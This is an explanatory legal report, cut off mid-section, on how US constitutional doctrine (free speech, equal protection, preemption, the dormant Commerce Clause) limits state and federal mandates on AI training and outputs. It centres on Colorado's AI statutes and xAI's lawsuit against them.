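# Legal limits on laws that require changes to AI training and outputs

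## What can a law order a developer to change, and what could stop it?

American lawmakers have begun to tell companies that build artificial intelligence models what those models may and may not produce. Minnesota has targeted software that creates fake nude images from photographs of people, and the federal government has made accuracy and political neutrality conditions for the chatbots it buys. Such a rule is a mandate, a legal duty that a developer can meet only by changing how it trains, instructs or filters a model, or what the model outputs. The developer is the company that builds a model or substantially modifies one. The deployer, often a different company, uses the model to make or support decisions about people, as a bank does when it screens loan applications. The law discussed here is that of the United States, where mandates must comply with the Constitution and developers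 have begun asking courts to strike them down.

### Where a developer can change a model

A large language model (LLM) produces text in reply to a user's prompt, and its behaviour results from several rounds of decisions. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) describes these decisions in unusual detail. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, filed it in April to sue Colorado's attorney general. A complaint sets out one party's allegations, and xAI wanted the judge to see every step as an act of editing, but its outline of the engineering is conventional.

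A developer first assembles a training corpus, deciding what to include and what to leave out. As an example of a change at this stage, xAI cites Chinese companies that remove politically awkward material from the data.

Pretraining comes next. The model predicts the next word or word fragment in a passage, and the training software compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the model's weights, the numerical values that hold what it has learned. Given "We saw the Golden Gate Bridge on our trip to San", the model might predict "Jose", and the adjustment would make "Francisco" more likely. A developer could alter this stage by repeating some texts more often than others, so that the model learns their patterns more strongly. Pretraining takes an enormous amount of computation, so an order that could be met only by repeating it would cost a developer far more than one that could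 be met at a later stage.

Fine-tuning adapts the pretrained model with smaller, higher-quality datasets, typically prompts paired with ideal answers. xAI suggests that a developer in Oklahoma City who dislikes the Denver Nuggets could use such pairs to make its chatbot name Shai Gilgeous-Alexander rather than Nikola Jokić as the best basketball player. Reinforcement learning uses rewards and penalties. The model produces several answers, and human raters, or a second model trained on their ratings, rank them according to the developer's rubric. One developer might reward bluntness on political subjects, while another might penalise anything that sounds insensitive.

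Two other controls do not change the model's weights. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the model receives before every query. One of Grok's includes an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they are well substantiated. An output filter scans an answer before the user sees it and can withhold a phone number or replace bomb-making instructions with a refusal.

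Lawmakers mostly ignore these distinctions. They describe the result they want and leave the developer to choose between retraining and a cheap filter. Some bills, however, would regulate the training itself. FIRE, a free-speech advocacy group that opposes most of the pending bills it surveys in *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026), reports that some would forbid training chatbots to give "emotional support".

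### Five kinds of mandate

Some mandates hold a developer responsible for harm that occurs when people rely on its model, but specify little about how to prevent it. Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, for example, would have required reasonable care against "algorithmic discrimination", but the state repealed and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026).

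A ban on outputs is narrower because it specifies what a system must not produce. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, in force since August 2026, forbids anyone who controls a website or app from letting users "nudify" a realistic image of an identifiable person.

A law can also require a system to do something. *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. Such a chatbot may engage with users only if its operator maintains a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line. Users whom the operator knows to be minors must get a reminder at least every three hours that they should take a break and that they are not talking to a human. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for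 actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The California statute also shows that one law can fall into more than one of these categories. It requires operators to publish their protocol, which is a disclosure duty, and to take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images for minors, which is close to a ban on outputs. It binds whoever makes the chatbot platform available in the state, rather than developers specifically, so it applies whether the company built the underlying model or only licensed it.

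Disclosure requirements are a borderline case under this definition. California's Assembly Bill 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, which they can do without changing the model. Disclosure requirements are included here because legislatures tend to pass them in the same statutes as the other kinds of requirements, and because developers challenge them on the same ground, that the state is forcing them to speak.

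The last kind is a condition on government contracts. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. That December, the director of the Office of Management and Budget issued guidance for carrying it out, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which instructed agencies to put two principles into every new contract for an LLM. "Truth-seeking" means factual accuracy and candour about uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers do not intentionally encode partisan judgments in outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Agencies may question a vendor about nearly every stage described above, from pretraining to system prompts and safety filters. They may also ask what the vendor changed to comply with the rules of any non-federal government,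 including state governments.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates much of the government's purchasing, has since issued its own clause, which took effect on 19 October 2026. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the agency dropped the ban on embedding ideological judgments and most references to the "unbiased AI principles" after industry objected. Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" a model for accuracy and objectivity. The government kept the right to test for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and to suspend a model at any time. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the Pentagon issued guidance to its own buyers a few days after the GSA clause took effect.

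A company can avoid a contract condition by not selling to the government, but it cannot avoid the other four kinds that way. The condition is still open to constitutional challenge, because courts sometimes find that making a benefit depend on what the recipient says burdens speech.

### Who may legislate, and within what limits

Congress can pass a law only if the Constitution grants it the power to do so. For AI that would usually be the power to regulate interstate commerce, which is broad. States don't need such a grant and can legislate generally for the health, safety and welfare of their residents. A president can set the terms on which agencies buy software, but an agency needs authority from a statute to regulate private developers. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that a licensing scheme for AI models would require a new act of Congress, since courts now hesitate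 to read such a large power into an old statute. Congress had not enacted a national AI framework when xAI sued in April 2026, and the first four examples above are all state laws.

Four constitutional rules limit what these bodies can do. The First Amendment protects freedom of speech against federal, state and local government. It applies both when government suppresses speech and when it compels speech by forcing a private party to make, carry or alter expression. Equal protection requires government to justify treating people differently, and the justification must be very strong when the ground is race. The Fourteenth Amendment guarantees equal protection against the states, and courts apply it to Congress through the Fifth Amendment.

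The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". Valid federal law can therefore displace state law, which is called preemption. Preemption is express when Congress writes it into a statute. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that a draft House bill of June 2026 would have expressly preempted state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years.

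Preemption can also be implied. *Federal Preemption* (2019), a primer by the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress on law and policy, describes two kinds. Conflict preemption applies when nobody could obey both laws, as would happen if a federal rule required a chatbot to answer some medical question and a state rule required it to refuse. It also applies when the state law is an obstacle to what Congress set out to achieve, a looser test that is more open to dispute. Field preemption applies when federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that it leaves no room for state rules. An express clause does not rule out an implied conflict, so a court may have to consider both.

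The remaining rule concerns trade between states. Courts read the Commerce Clause as limiting state laws even where Congress has passed nothing, which is known as the dormant Commerce Clause. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a court strikes down a state law if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive relative to its local benefits. Developers find this argument attractive because they tend to offer one model to the whole country. xAI, a Nevada company with its headquarters in California and no office in Colorado, pleaded that Colorado was regulating work done entirely elsewhere. It also claimed that the statute violated the speech and equal protection rules and was too vague to follow.

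Free speech and equal protection limit both Congress and the states, while preemption and the dormant Commerce Clause limit only the states. If Congress enacted a state's mandate word for word, the preemption and Commerce Clause objections would no longer apply, but the speech objection would be just as strong.

### How a court tests a law

In a free-speech case, the court first decides whether the law regulates speech. If it regulates only conduct, the court requires at most a rational basis, a test nearly every law passes. If it regulates speech, the court chooses a level of scrutiny. The Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech* (2024) observes that much of the legal analysis goes into that choice.

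Strict scrutiny, the hardest test, requires the government to prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, which in speech cases means that no less restrictive means would work. Intermediate scrutiny requires an important or substantial interest and a law that does not burden much more speech than necessary. The government bears the burden of proof under both tests, but under the rational-basis test the challenger must show that the law has no reasonable basis. Courts have accepted national security and the psychological well-being of minors as compelling interests, at least in some contexts, and legislators cite both for AI laws. The government also needs evidence that the harm is real and that the law would reduce it.

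The level of scrutiny depends mainly on whether the law is content-based, meaning that it applies to speech because of its subject. The Congressional Research Service's *Free Speech* (2023) illustrates the distinction with two Supreme Court cases on signs. A town that restricted "political" signs more than "ideological" ones had a content-based rule, which calls for strict scrutiny. A city that was stricter about signs advertising a business located elsewhere did not have a content-based rule, even though an inspector would have to read a sign to apply it. A viewpoint-based law goes further and depends on the opinion expressed, and courts sometimes strike such laws down without applying strict scrutiny. If a chatbot's answers count as speech, a ban on discussing elections would be content-based, a ban on criticising the governor would be viewpoint-based, and a limit on the hours of service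 would be neither.

Laws that compel a particular message are nearly always content-based because they change what the speaker says. Courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny to laws regulating commercial speech, such as advertising, and they apply a more lenient test to some laws requiring purely factual disclosures about a company's own product. Under equal protection, courts apply strict scrutiny to racial classifications and intermediate scrutiny to those based on sex.

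A challenger must also choose whether to argue that the law is invalid as it affects one party's activity (an as-applied challenge) or invalid in general (a facial challenge). A successful facial challenge can stop the state from enforcing the law against anyone. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws on how social media platforms moderate posts, the U.S. Supreme Court said it had "made facial challenges hard to win". The plaintiff has to show that a substantial number of the law's applications are unconstitutional relative to its legitimate ones, which requires working out what those applications are. Neither appeals court had done so, and the justices sent both cases back. A developer who loses a facial challenge can still bring an as-applied one later.

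Developers often sue before a law takes effect and ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that blocks enforcement while the case goes on. The judge considers whether the plaintiff is likely to win, whether it would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, and how the competing interests balance. A judge may refuse only because the evidence is still thin or the harm is not imminent. Neither granting nor refusing an injunction finally decides whether the law is valid, and a plaintiff who is refused one may still win at trial.

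These orders are provisional, as a dispute over Mississippi's statute on minors' use of internet platforms shows. The trade association NetChoice won a preliminary injunction before the Supreme Court decided *Moody*. Circuit Judge Higginbotham (2025), writing for the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi, later held that the trial judge should have examined the facts in more detail before finding that NetChoice was likely to succeed. The court vacated the injunction and sent the case back for that review, without deciding whether the statute was constitutional.

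## What did Colorado require, and what happened to its law?

Colorado was the first state to put broad restrictions on private companies' use of AI, according to Workforce Bulletin. xAI challenged the 2024 statute in a lawsuit that combines developers' main constitutional objections, and no court has ruled on any of them. The case was already on hold when the governor signed a replacement law, five weeks after xAI sued.

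### What the 2024 statute required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) rested mainly on its definition of "algorithmic discrimination". A system caused such discrimination if its use led to "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that put people at a disadvantage because of their race, sex, age, disability or another protected trait. On a natural reading, "unlawful" means that a difference in impact, such as a lender's software approving one group less often than another, would count only if some other law forbade it. xAI quotes the word in its complaint but still describes the statute as covering "raw statistical imbalances". The legislature made the definition less clear by not saying which other laws it meant, since discrimination laws differ on whether unintended effects are illegal.

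One of the definition's several exceptions became central to the lawsuit. It covered using a system for the "sole purpose" of "expanding an applicant, customer, or participant pool to increase diversity or ...". An employer that used AI to find candidates at colleges where it had never recruited would fit those words. An employer that used AI to favour some applicants over others would not obviously fit, because it would be choosing from the pool rather than expanding it. xAI reads the exception more broadly, as a safe harbour for a developer that builds its model to increase diversity.

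Most of the duties applied only to "high-risk" systems, meaning those that made a "consequential decision" or were a "substantial factor" in making one. A decision was consequential if it materially affected whether, or on what terms, a Colorado resident received education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. A substantial factor was something generated by AI that assisted the decision and could alter its outcome. The definition also included "any use" of AI to generate content about a person that served as a basis for the decision. xAI argues that this would cover a judge's AI-compiled spreadsheet of clerkship applicants' law schools and grades. A court might have avoided that result by still requiring that the output could change who got the job.

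Developers of these systems had to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. They also had to give deployers information about training data, testing and efforts to reduce bias, and publish a summary of how they managed the risks. If they discovered that a deployed system had probably caused discrimination, they had to notify the attorney general within 90 days. A developer that met these documentation duties, and any rules the attorney general issued, was presumed to have used reasonable care, though the state could try to rebut that presumption.

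Only the attorney general could enforce the statute. A violation was an unfair trade practice. xAI put the penalty at $20,000 per violation, the figure in Colorado's general consumer-protection law. A company had a defence if it found and fixed the problem itself, through testing, user feedback or internal review, and otherwise followed a recognised risk-management framework.

### When a general chatbot was covered

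xAI pleaded that Grok, its general chatbot, was high-risk because customers could use it to screen résumés or speed up mortgage underwriting. The statute excluded chatbots that answered questions under a policy against discriminatory or harmful content, unless they became a substantial factor in a consequential decision.

Coverage therefore depended on how people used the product. The duty of care would apply if a Denver employer licensed Grok to rank job applicants, but not if someone asked Grok to explain mortgage rates. A harder case is a landlord who pastes rental applications into the consumer version and asks which tenant to choose. xAI would have had a good defence there, because the duty extended only to risks from a system's "intended and contracted uses" and xAI's consumer terms prohibit high-stakes automated decisions about housing, jobs or credit. Its enterprise terms did not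 expressly prohibit such decisions, and xAI told the court it was gaining customers who would use Grok for decisions in lending, insurance and housing.

Whatever the risk, companies had to tell consumers that they were dealing with an AI system, unless this would be obvious to a reasonable person.

### From signature to lawsuit

Governor Jared Polis signed the bill with reservations on 17 May 2024 and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect in February 2026, as Workforce Bulletin reported. One of his concerns, which xAI quotes, was that the law regulated the results of AI use regardless of intent. Attorney General Philip Weiser, who would enforce the law, called it "really problematic" in August 2025. That month the legislature met in special session and considered a much lighter substitute, but only postponed the start to 30 June 2026. In March 2026 a working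 group convened by Polis proposed dropping the duty to reduce algorithmic discrimination, but no legislator had introduced the proposal when xAI sued on 9 April.

The complaint has six counts:

1. The duty of care would compel xAI to change what Grok says, and would do so according to viewpoint.
2. The disclosure duties would compel xAI to speak about discrimination.
3. Colorado would be regulating transactions that take place entirely in other states.
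4. The burden on interstate commerce would clearly exceed the local benefit.
5. The statute is too vague.
6. The diversity exception violates equal protection.

The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April, arguing that the statute would pressure companies to adjust their systems by demographic group. Chief Judge Daniel Domenico allowed it to join the same day, but he had little to decide, as the docket published in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* shows. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the federal government an unconditional right to join an equal-protection case once the Attorney General certifies that it is of general public importance, and Colorado did not oppose the motion.

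Three days later Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung approved a stay that all sides had accepted. It bars Weiser from starting an investigation or enforcement action over any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's planned motion for a preliminary injunction. The order covers SB 24-205 and any replacement enacted in the same legislative session, and its wording is not limited to violations by xAI. The company must file its motion, with an amended complaint if necessary, within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules.

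Chung reasoned that a stay would save expense and harm nobody. He expressed no view on who was likely to win. The order also suspended Colorado's 12 June deadline to file an answer, so the state had filed no defence on the merits. The docket, as updated on 16 November 2026, still had no answer, injunction motion or amended complaint, and its only entry since April concerned a lawyer's withdrawal.

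Senate Bill 26-189 was introduced on 1 May, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology legislation. Polis signed it on 14 May, and CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reported that it had broad bipartisan support.

Colorado repealed the old statute before its June start date, but the repeal does not take effect until 1 January 2027. On paper, the 2024 duties therefore apply from 30 June 2026 until the end of the year. They have had little practical force because of the stay and because, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Weiser confirmed that he would not enforce them over the summer. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls the old act "never implemented".

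### The vagueness claim

Due process requires a law to give ordinary people fair notice of what it demands and to set standards firm enough that officials cannot enforce it arbitrarily. xAI argues that SB 24-205 did neither, and that courts must apply these requirements especially strictly because the law affected speech.

xAI's best examples come from the diversity exception. The legislature did not define "historical discrimination", and xAI asks how far back a company may look and whether nineteenth-century mistreatment of Irish and Italian immigrants would qualify. "Diversity" is just as unclear, because the statute listed a dozen protected traits, from race to veteran status, without indicating which ones a company could try to diversify.

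xAI's other examples are weaker. It complains that "reasonable care" and "reasonably foreseeable" are undefined, but courts routinely apply both in negligence cases. It asks whose perception counts when a system discriminates based on a "perceived" trait. Discrimination laws often use that word to protect people such as a man whose employer wrongly believes he is Muslim, although its meaning is less obvious when software does the sorting. xAI also asks whether a single consumer's complaint would be a "credible report" that a developer had to pass on to the attorney general. The Colorado General Assembly had partly answered this by requiring the report to come from a deployer.

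The second half of the claim concerns Weiser's power. He could write the rules and was the only person who could enforce them, which xAI says would have let him pursue political opponents. His rules could have reduced the uncertainty by defining terms and giving examples, but he had adopted no final rules when xAI sued. Another provision, which xAI does not discuss in this count, may have added to the uncertainty by removing any obligation that would adversely affect free-speech rights. If training a model is protected speech, as xAI maintains, a developer could not have known which of its duties remained.

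How much vagueness a court would tolerate in SB 24-205 depends partly on whether the law regulates speech or only commercial decisions. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court said that civil rules for businesses may be less exact than criminal laws, but that a stricter test applies to laws that interfere with free speech. If SB 24-205 regulated only commercial decisions, most of the vagueness claim would probably fail, though the objection to "historical discrimination" would still have some merit.

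### What the replacement changed

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) regulates "automated decision-making technology", which processes personal data to produce scores, rankings, recommendations and similar outputs about people.

| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Link to the decision | AI output assists the decision and could alter its outcome | Output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome |
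| Fields | Eight, including housing and legal services | Seven; no legal services, and housing means leasing or buying a home in Colorado |
| Developer's duty of care | Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | None |
| Diversity exception | Yes | None |
| Information for deployers | Uses, training data, limitations, bias testing and mitigation | Uses, training data, limitations, instructions for monitoring and human review, notice of material updates |
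| Developer's public statement on discrimination risks | Yes | None |
| Developer's reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | None, but records for three years |
| Deployer's risk programme and annual impact assessment | Yes, with exceptions for some small deployers | None |
| Rights after an adverse decision | Reasons, correction of data, appeal with human review if technically feasible | Explanation within 30 days, correction of data, human review if commercially reasonable |
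| Chance to fix a violation | Defence for companies that found and cured it themselves | 60 days after notice where a cure is possible, until 2030; no guarantee for knowing or repeated violations |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |

The largest change for developers is that the new statute drops their duty of care. A developer that documented a serious risk of discrimination but did not change its model might have broken the old law. It can meet its own duties under the new statute by supplying information and keeping records.

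Developers still face some pressure to change their models, because SB 26-189 confirms that they can be liable under Colorado's existing discrimination laws. A developer can be liable when a deployer uses its product as the developer intended and the output materially influences an illegal decision. Courts must assign each company its share of the fault. Holland & Knight (2026) advised clients to review their AI contracts immediately, because the act voids clauses that would make one company cover liability for the other's discriminatory acts.

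The test for chatbots is also clearer. A chatbot is outside the act if nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and its usage policy forbids using its output in such decisions. Under the terms xAI described in April, the consumer version of Grok would probably qualify for this exclusion, but a version sold to lenders for judging loan applications would not.

### Are the old claims moot?

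A federal court can decide only live disputes, and a claim is moot once no order could help the plaintiff. xAI asked for a declaration and an injunction against SB 24-205. Its claims are not plainly moot while that statute remains on the books, but from 1 January an injunction would mostly forbid Weiser to enforce a statute that no longer exists. He could in theory pursue violations that occurred in the second half of 2026, but the stay bars that too.

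Repealing a law does not always end a lawsuit against it. In *Northeastern Florida Chapter of the Associated General Contractors v. Jacksonville* (1993), the Supreme Court allowed a challenge to continue because the city's new ordinance disadvantaged the plaintiffs in the same fundamental way as the old one. By that standard, the equal-protection count looks hard to save because the diversity exception is gone. The part of the first count that attacks the duty of care also looks hard to save.

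The objection to compelled disclosure has better prospects, because developers must still give documents to deployers. Those documents must describe "known harmful or inappropriate uses", a phrase from the old statute that xAI had criticised as undefined. The commerce claims could also return in revised form. A new vagueness claim would probably focus on when an output "materially influences" a decision, which the legislature left to the attorney general to clarify.

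His rules were still an interim draft at a public hearing on 26 October. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that business groups there complained about the short time to comply. EPIC, a privacy group, and two other advocacy organisations asked for stronger rules. Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, that companies should have at least twelve months after publication. He also objected that a draft presumption about material influence went further than the statute.

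The act requires the attorney general to adopt rules on explanations and human review by 1 January. If he finishes all of them that day, xAI's motion will be due on 29 January, and the company will have to decide whether to amend its complaint to challenge SB 26-189. Businesses must prepare for the new duties in the meantime, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned that the lawsuit could delay those duties. The April stay, read literally, already prevents Weiser from enforcing the new act until two weeks after the court rules on xAI's motion.

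## Are model outputs and training choices protected speech?

xAI's first objection to Colorado's statute was that it would compel the company to change what Grok says. The objection works only if Grok's answers, or the choices xAI makes in training it, are somebody's speech under the First Amendment. The developer could claim to speak through the model it designed. The user could claim to speak through the text that a prompt produces, and whoever reads that text could claim a right to receive it. User and reader are usually the same person, but the right to speak and the right to receive speech may not be equally strong.

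AI models currently have no speech rights of their own. Law professors Massaro and Norton argued in 2016 that existing doctrine posed surprisingly few barriers to speech rights for sophisticated AI speakers. Salib replies in a 2024 article, *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, that the Constitution extends these rights only to people within American jurisdiction, and to corporations because they are made up of people.

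### The developer

Developers rely mainly on *Moody v. NetChoice*, which involved a Texas law that barred large social media platforms from removing, demoting or labeling posts because of their viewpoint. All nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the lower courts had to redo their analysis. A majority of five, in an opinion by Justice Elena Kagan, also explained why Texas probably could not enforce the law against Facebook's News Feed or YouTube's homepage. Both platforms have written standards for what they will not show, such as hate speech. The majority reasoned that when the platforms apply those standards to select and order posts, they make expressive choices, as a newspaper editor does. It considered it irrelevant that the platforms show nearly everything users submit, or that nobody would mistake one user's post for Facebook's own opinion. It also said Texas could not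 justify the law by wanting a better balance of views.

In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) applies this reasoning to AI companies. Barthold regards a developer as making editorial choices when it selects training data, sets objectives for how the model should behave and builds guardrails. On this view, a company that trains its chatbot to refuse to write racist jokes is doing much the same as a platform that bans hate speech.

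Developers can also cite *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. The Court held that games communicate ideas, as books, plays and films do, even though the player partly determines what appears on screen. According to Salib, *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, a 2023 essay by Volokh, Lemley and Henderson, similarly argues that in many common cases a model's outputs are its creators' speech.

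Salib accepts *Brown* but thinks a language model is a different kind of software. In the game *Papers, Please*, the player is a border guard in a totalitarian state. Its designer may include some random events, but must keep them consistent with what the game is meant to convey. A language model's developer wants nearly the opposite, a system that can produce text on any subject from any point of view. GPT-4 can describe the mating behaviour of the western corn rootworm, though probably nobody at OpenAI has anything to say about rootworms. Nobody at Anthropic would call it a malfunction if Claude named Paul McCartney as its favourite Beatle when everyone at the company preferred George Harrison.

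Training can give a model values or a style, but Salib argues that this does not make the model's outputs the developer's own speech, and compares training to raising a child. If a mother teaches her daughter to be kind and the daughter says she loves Aunt Jennifer, the mother, who may dislike Aunt Jennifer, has not said that she loves her too.

Salib wrote before the Court decided *Moody*, and the decision weakens part of his argument. If a platform that admits nearly everything still speaks by excluding a few messages, the breadth of a model's outputs can't by itself defeat the developer's claim to speech protection. However, the platforms in *Moody* were arranging posts that people had written. OpenAI's model generated its answer about rootworms, and no one at the company considered that answer before the user saw it.

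The developer's claim therefore seems strongest when it has decided in advance how the model should treat a topic, and weakest for the many answers nobody anticipated. For example, xAI's instruction that Grok should not shy away from politically incorrect claims looks like a choice about expression. Salib distinguishes a model's outputs from the act of shaping them. He allows that people who rate a model's answers during training might be expressing their views, though he thinks they are more like a factory worker who rejects a faulty brake shoe.

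### What *Moody* left open

In a footnote, the *Moody* majority said it was not addressing feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online" and give people what they appear to want, without applying any independent content standards.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority but wrote separately about this problem. In one example, a platform's staff decide to remove posts supporting a political candidate and write an algorithm to find them. Barrett thought the First Amendment would protect the removals, even if no person reviewed each one, because the algorithm carries out the staff's choice. She thought the answer might be different for an algorithm that simply shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like. She also asked, but did not answer, whether any human being makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content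 and leave a large language model to determine what is hateful.

She also asked whether it would matter if executives abroad made the decisions, since foreign companies located abroad have no First Amendment rights. A Chinese AI developer could face that objection, although its American users would still have their own rights.

These remarks are not binding. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, questioned why Barrett had raised technologies that were not at issue, and Justice Clarence Thomas thought even the majority's discussion of Facebook and YouTube was unnecessary. But only four other justices fully supported that discussion, so EPIC's *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* treats Barrett as a possible swing vote. EFF, a digital-rights group, reads the decision more broadly, as protecting even customised feeds when a company selects the posts under its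 own content rules.

In *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, written for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that the footnote also covers chatbots because they mainly respond to users' prompts. Thayer overlooks the footnote's condition that the algorithm apply no independent content standards. A chatbot with a refusal policy applies such standards regardless of what the user wants. Thayer's argument fits better where a developer trains a companion chatbot almost entirely to keep people talking to it.

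### Code and weights

A developer might instead argue that the software itself is speech, whether or not its outputs are. The leading example is *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about an encryption program called Snuffle. Its author, an academic, wanted to publish the program and discuss it at conferences, but federal export rules required a licence. A district court and then a federal appeals court agreed that the rules restricted his speech. Mark and Scher stress that the ruling was narrow. It covered source code, which programmers write and read, and the appeals court did not extend it to object code, which only instructs a machine. The ruling is also not binding precedent.

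In *Junger v. Daley* (2000) and *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), later appeals courts recognised that code can express ideas but allowed the government more room to regulate what the code does when someone runs it than the ideas it expresses.

Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment likely protects the algorithms used in training, which engineers write in a readable language and discuss with one another. They think it probably does not protect a model's weights. No one reads trillions of numbers to learn another person's ideas, so weights resemble object code.

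This distinction would help a researcher whom the government barred from publishing a training method. It would help less if a company were ordered to retrain its model, because such an order concerns how the software functions, and these cases give function the least protection. The company would have to show that the function is itself expressive, which raises the dispute over whether outputs are protected speech again.

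### The user

Cass Sunstein, another law professor, has argued that AI is "the person's instrument". If the government forbids a chatbot to write a poem that someone has requested, it is regulating that person, even though software would generate the words.

Salib argues that a model's output is not the speech of the person who prompted it. If Amber asks her friend Betty for a haiku about fettuccine alfredo, the poem is Betty's speech. When Salib asked GPT-4 for such a haiku, it put cream in the dish, which the traditional recipe does not include. If that was a mistake, he says, it was not his. People generally use a model to get something they had not already thought of, and they often reject what they get.

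Mark and Scher disagree. They compare a language model to campaign spending, which amplifies the spender's message, and they doubt that a model's unpredictability would lead a court to deny protection.

Protection depends largely on how much of the message the user supplied. Someone who pastes in a letter to her senator and asks for better grammar is plainly speaking, while someone who asks which mortgage to choose is mostly listening. Salib accepts that in the first case a model can be a tool for speech, like a loudspeaker, and would apply intermediate scrutiny to laws that restrict it. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson would give such a tool full protection, as the internet has.

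Salib also agrees that a user who reads a model's slogan, likes it and posts it online has made it her own speech. A law against posting the slogan would therefore face the ordinary tests for restrictions on speech. By his reasoning, a law that stopped the model from generating the slogan would not face those tests, because she had not yet adopted it. In practice, though, either law would keep her from posting the model's slogan.

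### The listener

In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a federal law limited addressees' own First Amendment rights by requiring them to request delivery of "communist political propaganda" from abroad. The Postal Service could hold back such mail unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont wanted his copy of the *Peking Review*, and his claim did not depend on whether its Chinese publisher had First Amendment rights. Volokh has observed that the First Amendment covers even the words of foreign propagandists and dead people, because living Americans benefit from them.

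Barthold makes this his main argument. He contends that if the origin of the *Peking Review* did not matter, the origin of a chatbot's answer should not matter either. He cites *Smith v. California* (1959) in response to the suggestion that people are entitled only to whatever outputs remain after the government has regulated the developer. In that case, the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that made booksellers criminally liable for obscene books in their shops, because booksellers would stock fewer books and their customers would lose access to lawful ones.

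Salib agrees that listeners have rights but argues that they are weak when the speaker has none. He relies on two cases:

- In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), the government kept out a Belgian Marxist whom American academics had invited to speak. The Supreme Court recognised their interest in hearing him, but accepted a legitimate reason for excluding him and did not apply strict scrutiny.
- In *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), journalists wanted face-to-face interviews with particular prisoners. The Court upheld California's refusal because prisoners who became celebrities had caused disciplinary problems.

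Salib infers from these that the government needs only a genuine and legitimate reason to restrict AI outputs. Sunstein regards *Kleindienst* as a product of the government's unusual power over immigration. Salib answers with *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), another immigration case, in which the Court protected a foreign union organiser from deportation. Unlike the Belgian in *Kleindienst*, the organiser was already in the United States and so had speech rights of his own.

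That is a good answer to Sunstein, but it does not make Salib's standard right for every law. Courts also defer to officials in prisons, and neither case involved a ban on the ideas themselves, since Americans could still read the Belgian's books and prisoners could still write letters. Salib explains *Lamont* as a case about forcing dissidents to identify themselves, but the Court described the injury as a limit on the addressee's rights. Barthold's list of precedents has weaknesses too. He admits that *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), which protected a man who had obscene films at home, was partly about privacy.

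Even so, the listener's claim is probably the most secure of the three, because it does not require anyone to have intended the words. How much protection it gives against a safety law is much less certain.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

One of the first judges to consider the issue did so in a lawsuit over a boy's death. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, in April 2023. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that he became addicted to it, mostly talking to chatbots that imitated *Game of Thrones* characters. He killed himself in February 2024, moments after a last exchange with one of them. Garcia sued the developer, its founders and Google for wrongful death, product liability and deceptive trade practices, among other claims.

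The defendants in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025) asked Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the case, arguing mainly that the First Amendment barred it. She explained in her ruling that a judge deciding such a motion must assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. The evidence was therefore still untested.

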